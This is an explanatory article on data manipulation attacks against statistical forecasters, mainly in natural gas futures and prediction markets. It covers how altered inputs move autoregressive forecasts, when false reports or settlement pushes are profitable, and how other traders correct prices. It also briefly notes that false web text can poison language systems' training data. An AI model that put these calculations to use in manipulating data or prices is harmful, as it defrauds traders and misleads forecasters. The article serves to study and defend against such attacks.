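# Data Manipulation Attacks on Forecasters in Futures Markets and Other Real-World Settings

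## Forecasters, historical data and futures contracts

A data manipulation attack on a forecaster is a deliberate change to the forecaster's data, meant to move its forecast. The attacker alters the record of past prices, sales, temperatures or other figures but leaves the forecasting model alone, so the model produces a misleading prediction while working as its builders intended. Futures markets are a natural setting for studying these attacks because traders there stake money on what a price will be at a later date and use forecasts to decide which terms to accept. Electricity companies that predict demand and website owners who predict visitor numbers can also be targets, since both plan around figures that other people can influence.

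### Two uses of past data

A forecaster is a person or system that predicts future values or events from data about the past. It may be an analyst with a spreadsheet or a program that runs unattended. A forecaster may predict one number, such as tomorrow's gas price, or several, such as the price on each of the next ten trading days. The number of future steps it predicts is called its horizon.

Most statistical forecasters use historical data at two stages. First, a program learns the model by finding the numerical settings that best fit a long record of past values. Later, the finished model takes the most recent values and returns a forecast. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, did both with US natural gas prices. They learned a model from prices for 2014, and that model then needed only the five latest daily prices to forecast the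 next ten days.

A false figure in the learning data can distort the model and every forecast it makes, although one bad value among hundreds may have little effect. A false figure among the recent inputs leaves the model unchanged and affects only the forecasts made from that input, but it may have more influence there because it may be one of only five values. The same figure can also appear in both places. Yesterday's gas price is an input today, and next year it may be in the learning data for a new model.

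### The autoregressive model

The model that Alfeld and colleagues used is among the simplest in forecasting, and a reader can run it by hand. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its latest values. The number of past values in the sum is the model's order, usually written d. In symbols:

x(t) = α + θ₁ x(t−1) + θ₂ x(t−2) + … + θ_d x(t−d)

Here x(t) is the value at time t, each θ is a weight the forecaster has learned from the record, and α is a constant. Forecasters often subtract the average from the whole series first so they can drop α. A value of 1 then means one unit above average, and a negative value means below average.

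Alfeld and colleagues explain the method with a one-week example of order 2:

x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) − 0.6 x(t−2)

Each day's forecast is half the previous day's value, minus six tenths of the value from the day before that. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The forecaster uses these two values to forecast Wednesday through Friday.

| Day | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 |
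| Thursday | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 | −1.0 |
| Friday | 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0.6 × 0.4 | −0.74 |

Only Wednesday's forecast comes entirely from observed values. To forecast Thursday, the model needs a value for Wednesday, which has not happened yet, so the forecaster uses the 0.4 it has just calculated. Friday's forecast uses only the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday. Feeding each forecast back into the model to make the next is called recursive forecasting.

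Recursion can spread an error in the data through later forecasts. Suppose somebody recorded Monday's value wrongly. The mistake enters Wednesday's forecast directly, Thursday's through Wednesday's, and Friday's through both, so one wrong value alters the whole forecast. The gas model has order 5 and a horizon of ten days, so its forecasts for the last five days use only earlier forecasts as inputs.

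How long such an error lasts depends on the weights. Forecasters commonly use only weakly stationary models, in which the average of the series and the way its values vary together stay the same over time. The one-week model meets this condition. In such a model, the influence of any single value eventually fades, but it can still distort forecasts made before then.

A forecaster can also predict several days ahead without recursion, by building a separate model for each future day or one model that predicts all the days at once. These designs don't use earlier forecasts as inputs, but every forecast still depends on the recent values the forecaster received. Machine-learning methods, which by 2016 often outperformed traditional statistical models, also depend on those values.

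### Futures contracts

A futures contract is an agreement whose payment depends on the price of something at a set later date. In a natural gas example from Alfeld and colleagues, Charlotte and David agree on September 18 to a price of x dollars per hundred cubic feet of gas and a quantity q. On September 25 they will look up the market price, y, which neither knows yet. Charlotte will then pay David qy − qx dollars, or David will pay Charlotte if that figure is negative.

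Suppose they agree on a price of 30 cents per unit for 100,000 units of a hundred cubic feet each. If the price is 33 cents a week later, Charlotte owes David $3,000. If it is 28 cents, David owes her $2,000. No gas needs to change hands. Charlotte gains if the price ends up below 30 cents and David gains if it ends up above, so each wants the best available forecast of y before signing. Someone who expects 28 cents would want Charlotte's side of the contract, and someone who expects 33 would want David's.

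The example simplifies how a real futures market works. Two people who meet and choose their own terms have something closer to a forward contract, which is a private agreement, whereas a futures contract has standard terms and trades on an exchange. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, defines a futures contract as a binding agreement to buy or sell a commodity in the future at a price fixed at the start, which both sides can use to take on price risk or pass it on. A trader can meet the obligation by delivering the commodity, or can offset it with an opposite trade before delivery is due. The buyer and seller need never meet, because a clearing organisation becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller.

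### The settlement value

Charlotte and David's agreement depends on "the market price" on September 25, but gas sells at many prices in a single day. A workable contract therefore has to specify a settlement value, the official price or reading that determines what the contract pays. Exchanges also publish a settlement value every trading day, which clearing organisations use to calculate how much each trader has gained or lost so far.

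CME Group's *Natural Gas* explains how the exchange operator calculates the settlement value of the main US gas future. On a normal day, staff take all the trades in the most active contract between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. New York time and calculate their volume-weighted average price. If 300 contracts traded at $3.05 in those two minutes and 100 traded at $3.09, the settlement value would be $3.06. On the day a contract expires, the window for that contract is longer, from 2:00 to 2:30. If there are too few trades or offers to make the calculation, staff may use earlier data or other market information.

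The main natural gas contract ends in physical delivery at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. CME Group also lists several versions that settle in cash at a value taken from the main contract, so a price formed in a short stretch of trading also determines payments on those versions. One of them covers 10,000 million British thermal units (a measure of heat) of gas, according to CME Group's *Natural Gas (Henry Hub) Penultimate Financial*. US markets price gas per million British thermal units, so a one-cent change in price is worth $100 per contract.

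Prices often move by more than that. On October 19, 2026, the future for November delivery settled at $3.058, down 5.8 cents on the day (Morningstar, *Front Month Nymex Natural Gas Fell 1.86% to Settle at $3.0580*, 2026), a change of $580 on a contract of 10,000 units. Earlier in the year, the contract nearest to delivery settled as high as $7.46 in January and as low as $2.523 in April.

Forecasters also use settlement values as input data. The gas experiment of Alfeld and colleagues used settlement prices from a CME future, so a forecaster later uses the same price that determined payments between traders to predict the next settlement price.

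### Price indexes and other data about gas

Producers, traders, utilities and factories trade much physical gas in private deals off the exchange. Outsiders learn about these prices mainly through price indexes, which are published averages often compiled from trades that market participants report themselves. Many companies also sign supply contracts that require the buyer to pay the index price instead of a fixed one.

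The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate gas trade in the United States. FERC (2022) names Argus Media, Natural Gas Intelligence, Natural Gas Week and S&P Global Platts among the publishers of gas price indexes. Companies choose whether to report their trades to these publishers, and National Law Review's *FERC Updates Voluntary Gas Price Reporting Policy* (2022) describes a "dramatic decline" in reporting since 2010. Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of US Natural Gas Transactions* (2023), an analysis of gas companies' annual filings to FERC, found that 2022 had the largest volume of index-priced trades since the filings began and the smallest volume that companies might have reported to an index. Fewer reports were setting the price of more gas, so each report had more weight in the average.

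An autoregressive model of gas prices needs only past prices. Richer models also use data on gas storage, consumption and temperature. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes many of these figures in its *Natural Gas Weekly Update* (2025), which credits other sources for most of them.

| Data | Supplier | Where the figures begin |
|---|---|---|
| Futures prices | NYMEX, an exchange of CME Group | Trades on the exchange |
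| Prices for immediate delivery | Natural Gas Intelligence | Trades that companies choose to report |
| Gas in storage | The Energy Information Administration | Reports from storage operators |
| Gas consumption | LSEG, a financial data company | The company's own data service |
| Temperature | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Weather records |
| Drilling rigs at work | Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company | The company's own count |

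Temperature affects gas demand because so much gas goes to heating. Analysts track it in heating degree days, which measure how far temperatures fall below the level at which buildings need heat. In one December week in 2025, US heating degree days dropped 8.3 percent and gas demand, including exports, dropped 11.5 percent, according to the American Gas Association's *Natural Gas Market Indicators* (2025), which uses demand estimates from S&P Global.

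The storage figure is the most official of the group, but it too is based on company reports. Operators of underground storage fields report to EIA how much gas they held at 9 a.m. on Friday. The survey covers about 95 percent of storage capacity in each of five regions, and EIA publishes its estimates at 10:30 a.m. the following Thursday (EIA, 2023).

Forecasters try to predict this number before it is published, with mixed success. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026) reported that they expected the release of December 3, 2026 to show stocks falling by 23 billion cubic feet, but the official fall was 4 billion. In three weeks of the previous July, the forecasts missed by 2, 2 and 7 billion. Honest forecasters using untampered data still miss by varying amounts, so a bad forecast is poor evidence that anyone has tampered with the inputs.

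### The assumption of honest reporting

Nearly every supplier in this chain depends on someone earlier in it to report data honestly. Forecasters ordinarily assume that people do, which Alfeld and colleagues call a standard assumption of the field. By "honestly" they mean "in a way that does not seek to influence the outcome".

Honesty in this sense is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A survey may miss a twentieth of storage capacity, or a clerk may mistype a price, without any dishonesty. Statisticians have long had methods for such errors, which fall in no particular direction and tend to cancel out over a long record. Deliberate errors may not cancel out, because the person introducing them can shift the data in the same direction every time and choose the days when a shift will have the most effect.

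US gas regulation includes a similar assumption. When a company reports its trades to an index publisher and meets certain minimum standards, FERC says it applies a rebuttable presumption that the reports are accurate, timely and in good faith. The rule's purpose is sensible, since companies might stop reporting altogether if they feared punishment for every mistake, but it leaves someone else to find false reports.

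The 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues is an early study of data manipulation in time series, where the order of the values matters. Researchers had studied the security of machine learning for years, but mainly in classification, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter, and in regression, which estimates one quantity from others. Alfeld and colleagues asked how a market participant seeking profit could alter someone else's forecast by changing a few of the past values it uses.

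## What counts as a data manipulation attack

A data manipulation attack is a deliberate change to the data, not the model, made to influence a forecast. The definition applies whatever the attacker hopes to gain from influencing the forecast.

A data manipulation attack can use accurate figures. The standard of honesty that Alfeld and colleagues set for reported data suggests a practical test, which is whether the figure would have been the same if nobody behind it had cared what a forecaster would predict from it. A storage operator who corrects last week's typing error may move forecasts, but passes the test because they would have sent the correction anyway. A company that runs idle machines overnight only to raise its demand figures fails, even though its meter readings are accurate.

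One US law, *42 USC 17302*, comes close to this definition. It forbids a person to give a federal agency false wholesale prices for crude oil, gasoline or petroleum distillates with the intent of affecting the data the agency compiles for statistics or analysis. Because the offence concerns the record itself, a prosecutor need not show that any price moved. The law is narrower than the definition because it covers only false or misleading information in legally required reports about oil and its products.

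### Four routes into the data

The most direct method is to report a false value. A trader can tell an index publisher about a sale at a price that nobody paid, or a company can misstate how much fuel it holds. Lying takes almost no money or effort, and the attacker can choose whatever number suits them. But they risk being caught, because an investigator can usually compare the report with a true record, such as an invoice or a meter log.

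An attacker can also change the thing that is measured. Alfeld and colleagues describe a hacker who controls a network of infected computers and sends false visits to a website whose owner forecasts traffic. They also describe a paper mill that turns on heaters or cuts production to alter its electricity use. The counters and meters in these examples work properly. Each unit of change requires the attacker to use extra electricity or lose output, and the attacker may be able to change the measurement in only one direction. For example, the hacker can add visits but cannot remove real ones.

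In a market, traders create much of the data, so an attacker can produce misleading figures by trading or placing orders. Spoofing is one such attack, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. The exchange records each order correctly, but only the trader knows it was never meant to be filled. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that attackers in finance often work through such legitimate channels, have small budgets and need to keep their changes plausible.

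The remaining route is to publish false text, which can mislead a forecaster that reads news or other documents. This is easy because anyone can post online. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) points out that developers of language systems often gather training text from the web and never inspect it by hand. An attacker can get false material into such a collection by posting it. People had already used crude versions of this method against Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A forecaster that learns from web text has the same weakness.

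### When the attacker acts, and with what aim

An input attack alters the recent data fed to a trained model, while a training attack alters the data used to train it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage in its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). In the gas model of order 5, a false price stops being an input once five newer prices have arrived. A false price in the training data keeps affecting the model until someone retrains it.

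The literature uses the term "poisoning" inconsistently. NIST uses it for attacks at the training stage, but *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on the inputs to a model that is already fixed. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) calls that earlier work a deployment-time attack and calculates a training attack, using company profits as an example.

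Attackers also differ in what they want the forecast to be. An attractive attack pulls it toward a chosen target, and a repulsive attack pushes it as far as possible from its honest value. In the one-week model, the honest forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, where 2 is Tuesday's value and 1 is Monday's. Suppose the attack budget, the most the attacker can change the values in total, is 1. An attacker who wants a forecast of 1.0 can get it by lowering Monday's value from 1 to 0. An attacker who only wants the forecast to be as far off as possible could equally well raise Monday's value to 2, because the resulting forecast of −0.2 is also 0.6 away from the honest one.

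A trader with a futures position will usually need an attractive attack, since an error in the wrong direction could cost money. A repulsive attack suits a rival who benefits whenever the forecaster is unreliable. Alfeld and colleagues define both but develop only the attractive one.

The attacker in the calculation sees every past value before changing any of them. That fits a company that rewrites its old accounts, but not the paper mill, which cannot change how much electricity it has already used. An attacker who must act day by day chooses each change before knowing the values that follow, and so can waste effort or miss a chance to shift the forecast with a small change.

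Suppose the attacker again wants a forecast of 1.0 for Wednesday and on Monday expects Tuesday's value to be 3.2. Honest data would then produce 1.0, so the attacker leaves Monday's value alone. Tuesday's value turns out to be 2. The attacker must now raise it by 1.2, but the budget is 1, so the best forecast they can get is 0.9. An attacker with the full record could have reached 1.0 by lowering Monday's value by 1. Alfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a day-by-day attacker can never do better than one with the full record. Their results are therefore an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve by creating false traffic or real electricity demand day by day.

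### Other kinds of abuse

A data manipulation attacker profits because others have misleading information. Insider trading is different because the insider uses true information that others lack and does not alter the data. Title 7 (Agriculture) of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal law on futures trading, makes them separate felonies. One provision covers exchange staff and others who trade on confidential information from inside the exchange. Another covers people who knowingly send false or misleading reports about crops or markets.

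A person who can influence an outcome is not necessarily manipulating data either. In February 2026, the CFTC (2026) published an advisory after two cases on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. In one, a political candidate traded on his own candidacy. A candidate knows his plans before the public does and can change them, but he can trade on them without altering any record that others use to make forecasts.

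Whether an attack counts as data manipulation depends on what the attacker alters. Someone who breaks into a database and changes last week's prices has carried out a data manipulation attack. If they break into a forecasting program and rewrite its weights, they have attacked the model instead. NIST lists control of the model separately from control of the data, and leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to ordinary cybersecurity.

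An honest error is not an attack, because it is not meant to mislead. For example, the gas company Dominion once sent in a wrong storage figure by mistake, which was not an attack regardless of its effect on prices. The word "knowingly" in the federal ban on false market reports protects people who make such mistakes. In practice, it can be hard for a forecaster to tell an error from an attack, because the forecaster sees only the wrong number and may have no evidence about why somebody sent it.

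Moving a forecast and manipulating the settlement value are different, and this distinction causes the most trouble. Suppose a trader holds gas contracts that pay more when the price is high, and buys heavily during the minutes of trading that determine the settlement value, raising it from $3.00 to $3.05. A forecast of $3.00 made from good data is now off by five cents, even though the forecast hasn't changed. The trader changed the outcome and would have profited even if nobody had made a forecast.

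The two abuses can overlap, because today's settlement value is an input to tomorrow's forecast. If the trader also bought to mislead tomorrow's forecasters, the purchases were a data manipulation attack too. A conviction for "manipulation" may concern a false record, a distorted price or both. The paragraph of the U.S. Code that makes price manipulation a felony also covers false market reports, and another section of the same title counts sending a false report as a form of unlawful manipulation.

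### Hard cases

A company that is up for sale might move some real sales from one quarter into the next so that its profits seem to be recovering. The 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues gives this as an example of manipulation that can be legal, and every figure in the accounts may be true. It still counts as an attack if the company chose the dates to raise the buyer's forecast, but not if the customer asked for later delivery.

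A factory might actually use more power so that the electricity company will forecast it as a heavy user. This also counts as a data manipulation attack, because the factory would have used less if nobody had been forecasting. If it keeps using that much all year, its behavior still technically meets the definition, but the forecast is correct and nobody has been misled.

If a person warms an official thermometer only to win a bet on the day's temperature, this is manipulation of an outcome, not a data manipulation attack. The damage to the weather record is a side effect, although it harms a forecaster who later uses the record as much as intentional damage would. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that in April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering of this kind at a Paris airport, and that the cause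 of the temperature jump was still unknown. A proven case would be evidence that outsiders can reach the instruments, even if it fell outside the definition.

### When the attack is a practical concern

A possible attack may still be one that nobody has reason to carry out. The argument that data manipulation is a practical concern for a given forecaster needs four premises:

1. Some party would profit from the wrong forecast, even after other traders react.
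2. A change that this party can afford would move the forecast far enough.
3. The party can reach the data.
4. Nobody catches the change until it has paid.

The gas contract between Charlotte and David shows why a wrong forecast doesn't automatically produce a profit. David wants to agree on a low price because he gains if gas ends up more expensive than agreed. Suppose Charlotte would expect 31 cents per unit from honest data, but David's manipulation makes her expect 28. If she accepts 28 cents for 100,000 units, David can expect to gain $3,000. But other traders who still expect 31 cents have a reason to offer her 29 or 30, and David must then match them or lose the contract. If competition pushes the price back to 31, David earns nothing from the manipulation, even though Charlotte's forecast is still wrong.

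The change must also be worth its cost. If David can bring the forecast down to 28 cents only by selling gas at a loss of $4,000, he ends up $1,000 poorer even if he succeeds. The forecast may also barely respond. If everything he can afford to do lowers it only from 31 cents to 30.9, he can expect to gain at most $100.

Having a motive and money does not give an attacker access to the data. A trader may know exactly which storage figure would lower the forecast but be unable to change it, because other companies operate the storage fields and submit the reports. The need for access is easy to overlook in laboratory work, where researchers let the simulated attacker edit the data. Their experiments can measure how far a forecast would move, but they cannot establish that anyone outside the laboratory has the same access.

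If an index publisher finds the false report before Charlotte signs, David gains nothing. If the publisher finds it a month after the contract has paid, he already has the money, but the risk of a penalty can still deter him from attacking in the first place. A one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 penalty costs him $5,000 on average, which is more than the $3,000 he hoped to gain. Alfeld and colleagues mention both closer inspection and harsher punishment as ways for a forecaster to restrain an attacker.

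Profit here includes gains outside trading, such as a cheaper electricity supply or a better price for a company. A saboteur who wants a forecast to fail for the damage it causes doesn't need to profit, but still needs access, a change within their means and enough time before discovery.

The premises must hold for the same party, the same data and the same moment. An experiment on a sensitive gas model and a conviction for false reporting in some other market do not together establish a threat to either forecaster. The premises also affect one another. A larger change moves the forecast further but is easier to notice, so an attacker may be able to make one change that works and another that escapes notice, but no single change that does both. However, a company that reports its own trades to a price index may also hold contracts that depend on gas prices, so the party with the motive already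 has access to the data.

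## Who gains when someone else's forecast is wrong

A trader can gain from someone else's wrong forecast by getting a better price from them. Suppose that, with honest data, a buyer and a seller of gas would both expect a settlement value of $3.00 per unit and agree on that price for a contract of 10,000 units. The seller alters the buyer's data, which raises the buyer's forecast to $3.15. If the buyer agrees to pay $3.15, the seller can expect to gain 15 cents per unit, or $1,500 per contract. If they agree on the midpoint of $3.075, the seller's expected gain is $750.

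The seller can still lose money on the contract. If gas settles at $3.30, a seller who agreed on $3.15 owes the buyer $1,500. At the honest price they would have owed $3,000, so the attack still saved them $1,500.

Alfeld and colleagues point out that each side of a gas contract can gain when the other side's forecast is wrong. But the error has to be in the right direction. A seller doesn't gain from making the buyer's forecast too low, because a buyer whose forecast falls to $2.85 will refuse to pay even $3.00.

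### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable on average if:

position size × price concession > cost of the change + expected penalty

The position size is the number of units in the attacker's contracts. The price concession is how much the attack improves the attacker's price per unit. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose altering the data costs the seller $4,000 and carries a 5 percent chance of a $200,000 fine. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the attack has to bring in more than $14,000 to be profitable. At a concession of 15 cents, each contract brings in $1,500, so the seller needs ten contracts. If the two sides split the difference, the seller gains half as much per contract and needs 19.

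A false figure costs the same to send whether the sender holds one contract or a hundred, so large traders have more reason to attack than small ones. But a large position may attract a regulator's attention, which raises the chance of punishment. Some penalties, such as prison, are hard to value in dollars and may deter a trader who would risk a fine.

The cost can also depend on how far the attacker moves the forecast. For a paper mill that changes its real electricity use, Alfeld and colleagues approximate the cost as growing with the square of the change, so a change twice as large costs four times as much. If the gas seller's costs grow the same way and moving the buyer's forecast by 15 cents costs $900, moving it by 30 cents costs $3,600. If the buyer always accepts the forecast price, a seller with one contract makes $600 from the smaller shift and loses $600 on the larger one, before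 any penalty. The best shift is 12.5 cents, for a profit of $625. With two contracts, the best shift is 25 cents, for a profit of $2,500. Doubling the position therefore quadruples the profit, but the larger shift requires a larger change, which is easier to notice.

### Options and positions tied to an index

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Its value depends on volatility, which is how widely the market price of that thing swings. Alfeld and colleagues note that traders price options using forecasts of volatility, and that a higher forecast generally means a higher option price.

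Suppose an option gives its holder the right to buy gas at $3.00. If gas is equally likely to end at $2.80 or $3.20, the holder makes 20 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, so the option is worth 10 cents per unit on average. If altered data lead a buyer to expect $2.70 or $3.30 instead, the buyer will value the option at 15 cents. On 10,000 units, the seller can gain up to $500 from the higher price.

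The average forecast is $3.00 in both cases, so someone selling options only has to make past prices look more erratic. They can do this with false figures that are too high one day and too low the next. A forecaster who checks only whether the errors cancel out would miss the manipulation. Someone who wants to buy options cheaply would instead want to make past prices look smoother than they were.

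A company whose contracts pay a published index price may be able to gain without misleading a trading partner. If it is due to sell a million units at the index price, each cent added to the index brings it $10,000. It could raise the index with a false report or with real trades. Economists have studied the second method since a 1992 paper by Kumar and Seppi. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises their argument that a trader can take a position that depends on a price, trade the underlying asset to move that price, and profit if the gain on the position exceeds the cost of the trades. The company might buy 100,000 units for 5 cents more than they are each worth, losing $5,000. If this raises the index by 2 cents, it gains $20,000 on its sales, even if nobody's forecast was wrong.

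### How other traders can correct the error

The buyer in the first example dealt with only one seller. On an exchange, many traders set the price together, which is the strongest reason to doubt that misleading one forecaster is profitable. If a misled buyer buys enough to raise the price, traders with better forecasts will sell to them until it falls back.

The misled buyer may still lose money by paying slightly too much or by holding more gas than they should. But that money is shared among everyone who sold to them, while the attacker alone paid for the attack. The forecast may be wrong by 15 cents while the buyer overpays by only half a cent, or $50 per contract. At that rate, the seller who needed ten contracts to cover $14,000 in costs would now need more than 280.

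Most research on this question concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. The price of such a contract serves as a forecast of the event's probability, so someone who wants to mislead observers may try to move it. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that these attempts can make the price more accurate. In their model, a manipulator will sacrifice trading profit to bring the price close to a target. Other traders do not know the target, but they can estimate it and allow for it in advance, so the average target has no effect on the price. The rest of the manipulator's trading is unpredictable and is not based on information about the event. Well-informed traders can profit by trading against it, which gives them more reason to become informed and to trade.

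In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, one of the paper's authors takes the argument far enough to welcome rich manipulators to futures markets on climate change.

Laboratory experiments give the objection some support. In one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned extra money if prices were high. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could not trade and had to guess an asset's value from its market price. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private hint that was right two times in three. Some traders earned a bonus if observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

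These experiments found that manipulators did no harm, a weaker result than the improvement the theory allows. There is also some doubt about the basis of the first experiment, a 1988 design by Plott and Sunder in which markets combined their traders' scattered information. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger attempt to repeat the 1988 findings largely failed, although markets with a different mix of features did combine information reliably.

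### Experiments in which manipulation worked

David Porter worked on both of those experiments and on a later one that had the opposite result. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave a single manipulator a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and earned money only when observers bet on the wrong value.

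Without a manipulator, the average price had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.69 with the best estimate from all the traders' hints combined. In the sessions with manipulators, the correlation was only 0.02. Observers did no better than guessing, and those with no experience of such markets tended to bet on the wrong value.

Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each version. Few traders in a large futures market could supply a third of its money. Most surprisingly, the manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, even though they had no reason to care about trading losses. The expense of moving a price may therefore deter manipulators less than the objection implies.

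Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage by itself. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people in the role of managers made too little use of market prices when they suspected manipulation, even if nobody was manipulating. A rival who benefits from a company's bad decisions could therefore gain from suspicion without moving the price.

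Evidence from real markets used to support the objection. In a 1998 study at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed large bets and then cancelled them, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Studies of political betting markets also found that prices usually returned to near their earlier levels soon after someone tried to move them.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They chose 817 markets on politics, war, sport and other subjects, and randomly decided whether to push each market's probability up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. They compared the average price in the markets they had pushed up with the average in those they had pushed down.

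| Time after the trade | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected the error slowly, and more than half of it remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each bets only a moderate amount against a price they think is wrong. Some traders may also treat the new price as evidence and change their minds. In a simulation with 11 traders who kept their own opinions, the price recovered only about 40 percent of the way. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not recover at all.

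The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results, at an average cost of about $16 per trade.

Neither experiment measured whether the manipulation was profitable. Someone who pushes a price up has to buy at rising prices, then pushes it back down by selling. To profit, they would usually need to gain from the higher price in some other way, such as through another contract whose value depends on it.

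### When correction fails

Correction is weakest in markets with few traders. After a week, traders on Manifold had undone 17 percent of the push in markets with fewer traders than the median, and 33 percent in the others. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they had undone 37 percent. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign traders to markets at random, so something else about the busy markets may explain part of the difference. They suspect that a push of the same size might last longer in a very valuable market, because it would cost more to undo, but nobody has tested this.

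Private deals can avoid correction altogether, because no other trader sees the price in time to offer a better one. The attack works best when the buyer has no public price for comparison. A buyer of ordinary gas futures can look up the exchange price and refuse to pay $3.15, but a factory negotiating ten years of supply at a remote site may have little to go on except its own forecast.

A false figure is also harder to correct when many forecasters use it. In the experiments described above, the manipulators could trade but could not change other traders' information, which a data manipulation attack may do. If most gas traders forecast from the same false figure, their forecasts rise together and the exchange price moves towards $3.15. The attacker can then sell to anyone at the higher price. The well-informed traders in Hanson and Oprea's model cannot correct the price if the attack has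 misled them too.

A few traders with independent data could still bet against the crowd, but they may lack the money to move the price back, or may start to doubt their own figures. The Manifold results suggest that a second source helps traders correct the price. When a question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting website, traders undid 47 percent of the push within a week, compared with 23 percent for other questions. But the Metaculus group was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

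Even a very large market may correct an error too late. Dai and colleagues at Stanford University and Singapore Management University studied a five-minute bet on Bitcoin offered by the prediction market Polymarket. The bet pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start. The traders in the study moved the settlement value, the price that decided the bet, and did not need to mislead a forecaster. The study is still useful evidence on how much traders can earn from a brief price error.

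After the bet launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even and a small price move could decide it. In those close periods, about a quarter of the price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect.

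The researchers then examined the tenth of periods with the most unusual late bursts, about 1,600 periods. A side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance lost 34 percent of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. This comparison alone does not prove manipulation, because sudden news could also cause a burst of trading and overturn a bet. More convincingly, the late trading no longer concentrated in close periods after Polymarket began settling the bets on a 60-second average in August 2026, a change that made a last-second push much less effective.

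Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts gained $8.2 million in the suspect periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect periods. Because the researchers chose these accounts by their profits in those same periods, the group may include traders who were merely lucky.

The market for the bet was far smaller than the Bitcoin market the manipulators had to move. In a typical period, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But the push had to last only until the bet settled. In a similar bet over fifteen minutes, late trading rose only about 7 percent, with no reversal afterwards. The researchers suggest that a longer period gives the price more time to move away from its starting point, so one late push is less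 likely to decide the result.

A data manipulation attack can exploit the same delay if the buyer signs a contract before other traders correct the price.

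## How far a small change in the data moves a linear forecast

The seller in the previous section's examples could raise a buyer's forecast by 15 cents. The size of the data change needed to do this depends on the buyer's model. If the model is linear, meaning that each forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, anyone who knows the weights can calculate that size exactly. Autoregressive models are linear even when they forecast recursively, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

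### The one-week model with altered data

The one-week model forecasts Wednesday, Thursday and Friday from the values for Monday and Tuesday, M and T. Wednesday's forecast is 0.5T − 0.6M. Thursday's is half of that minus 0.6T, which comes to −0.3M − 0.35T. Putting both into the rule for Friday gives 0.21M − 0.475T. An attacker who adds an amount δ to one of the two values therefore shifts the forecasts as follows:

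| Change to the data | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add δ to Monday | −0.6δ | −0.3δ | +0.21δ |
| Add δ to Tuesday | +0.5δ | −0.35δ | −0.475δ |

A given change in the data shifts a linear forecast by the same amount whatever the honest values are. So an attacker who only wants to raise the forecast by a certain amount can plan the change without seeing the rest of the data.

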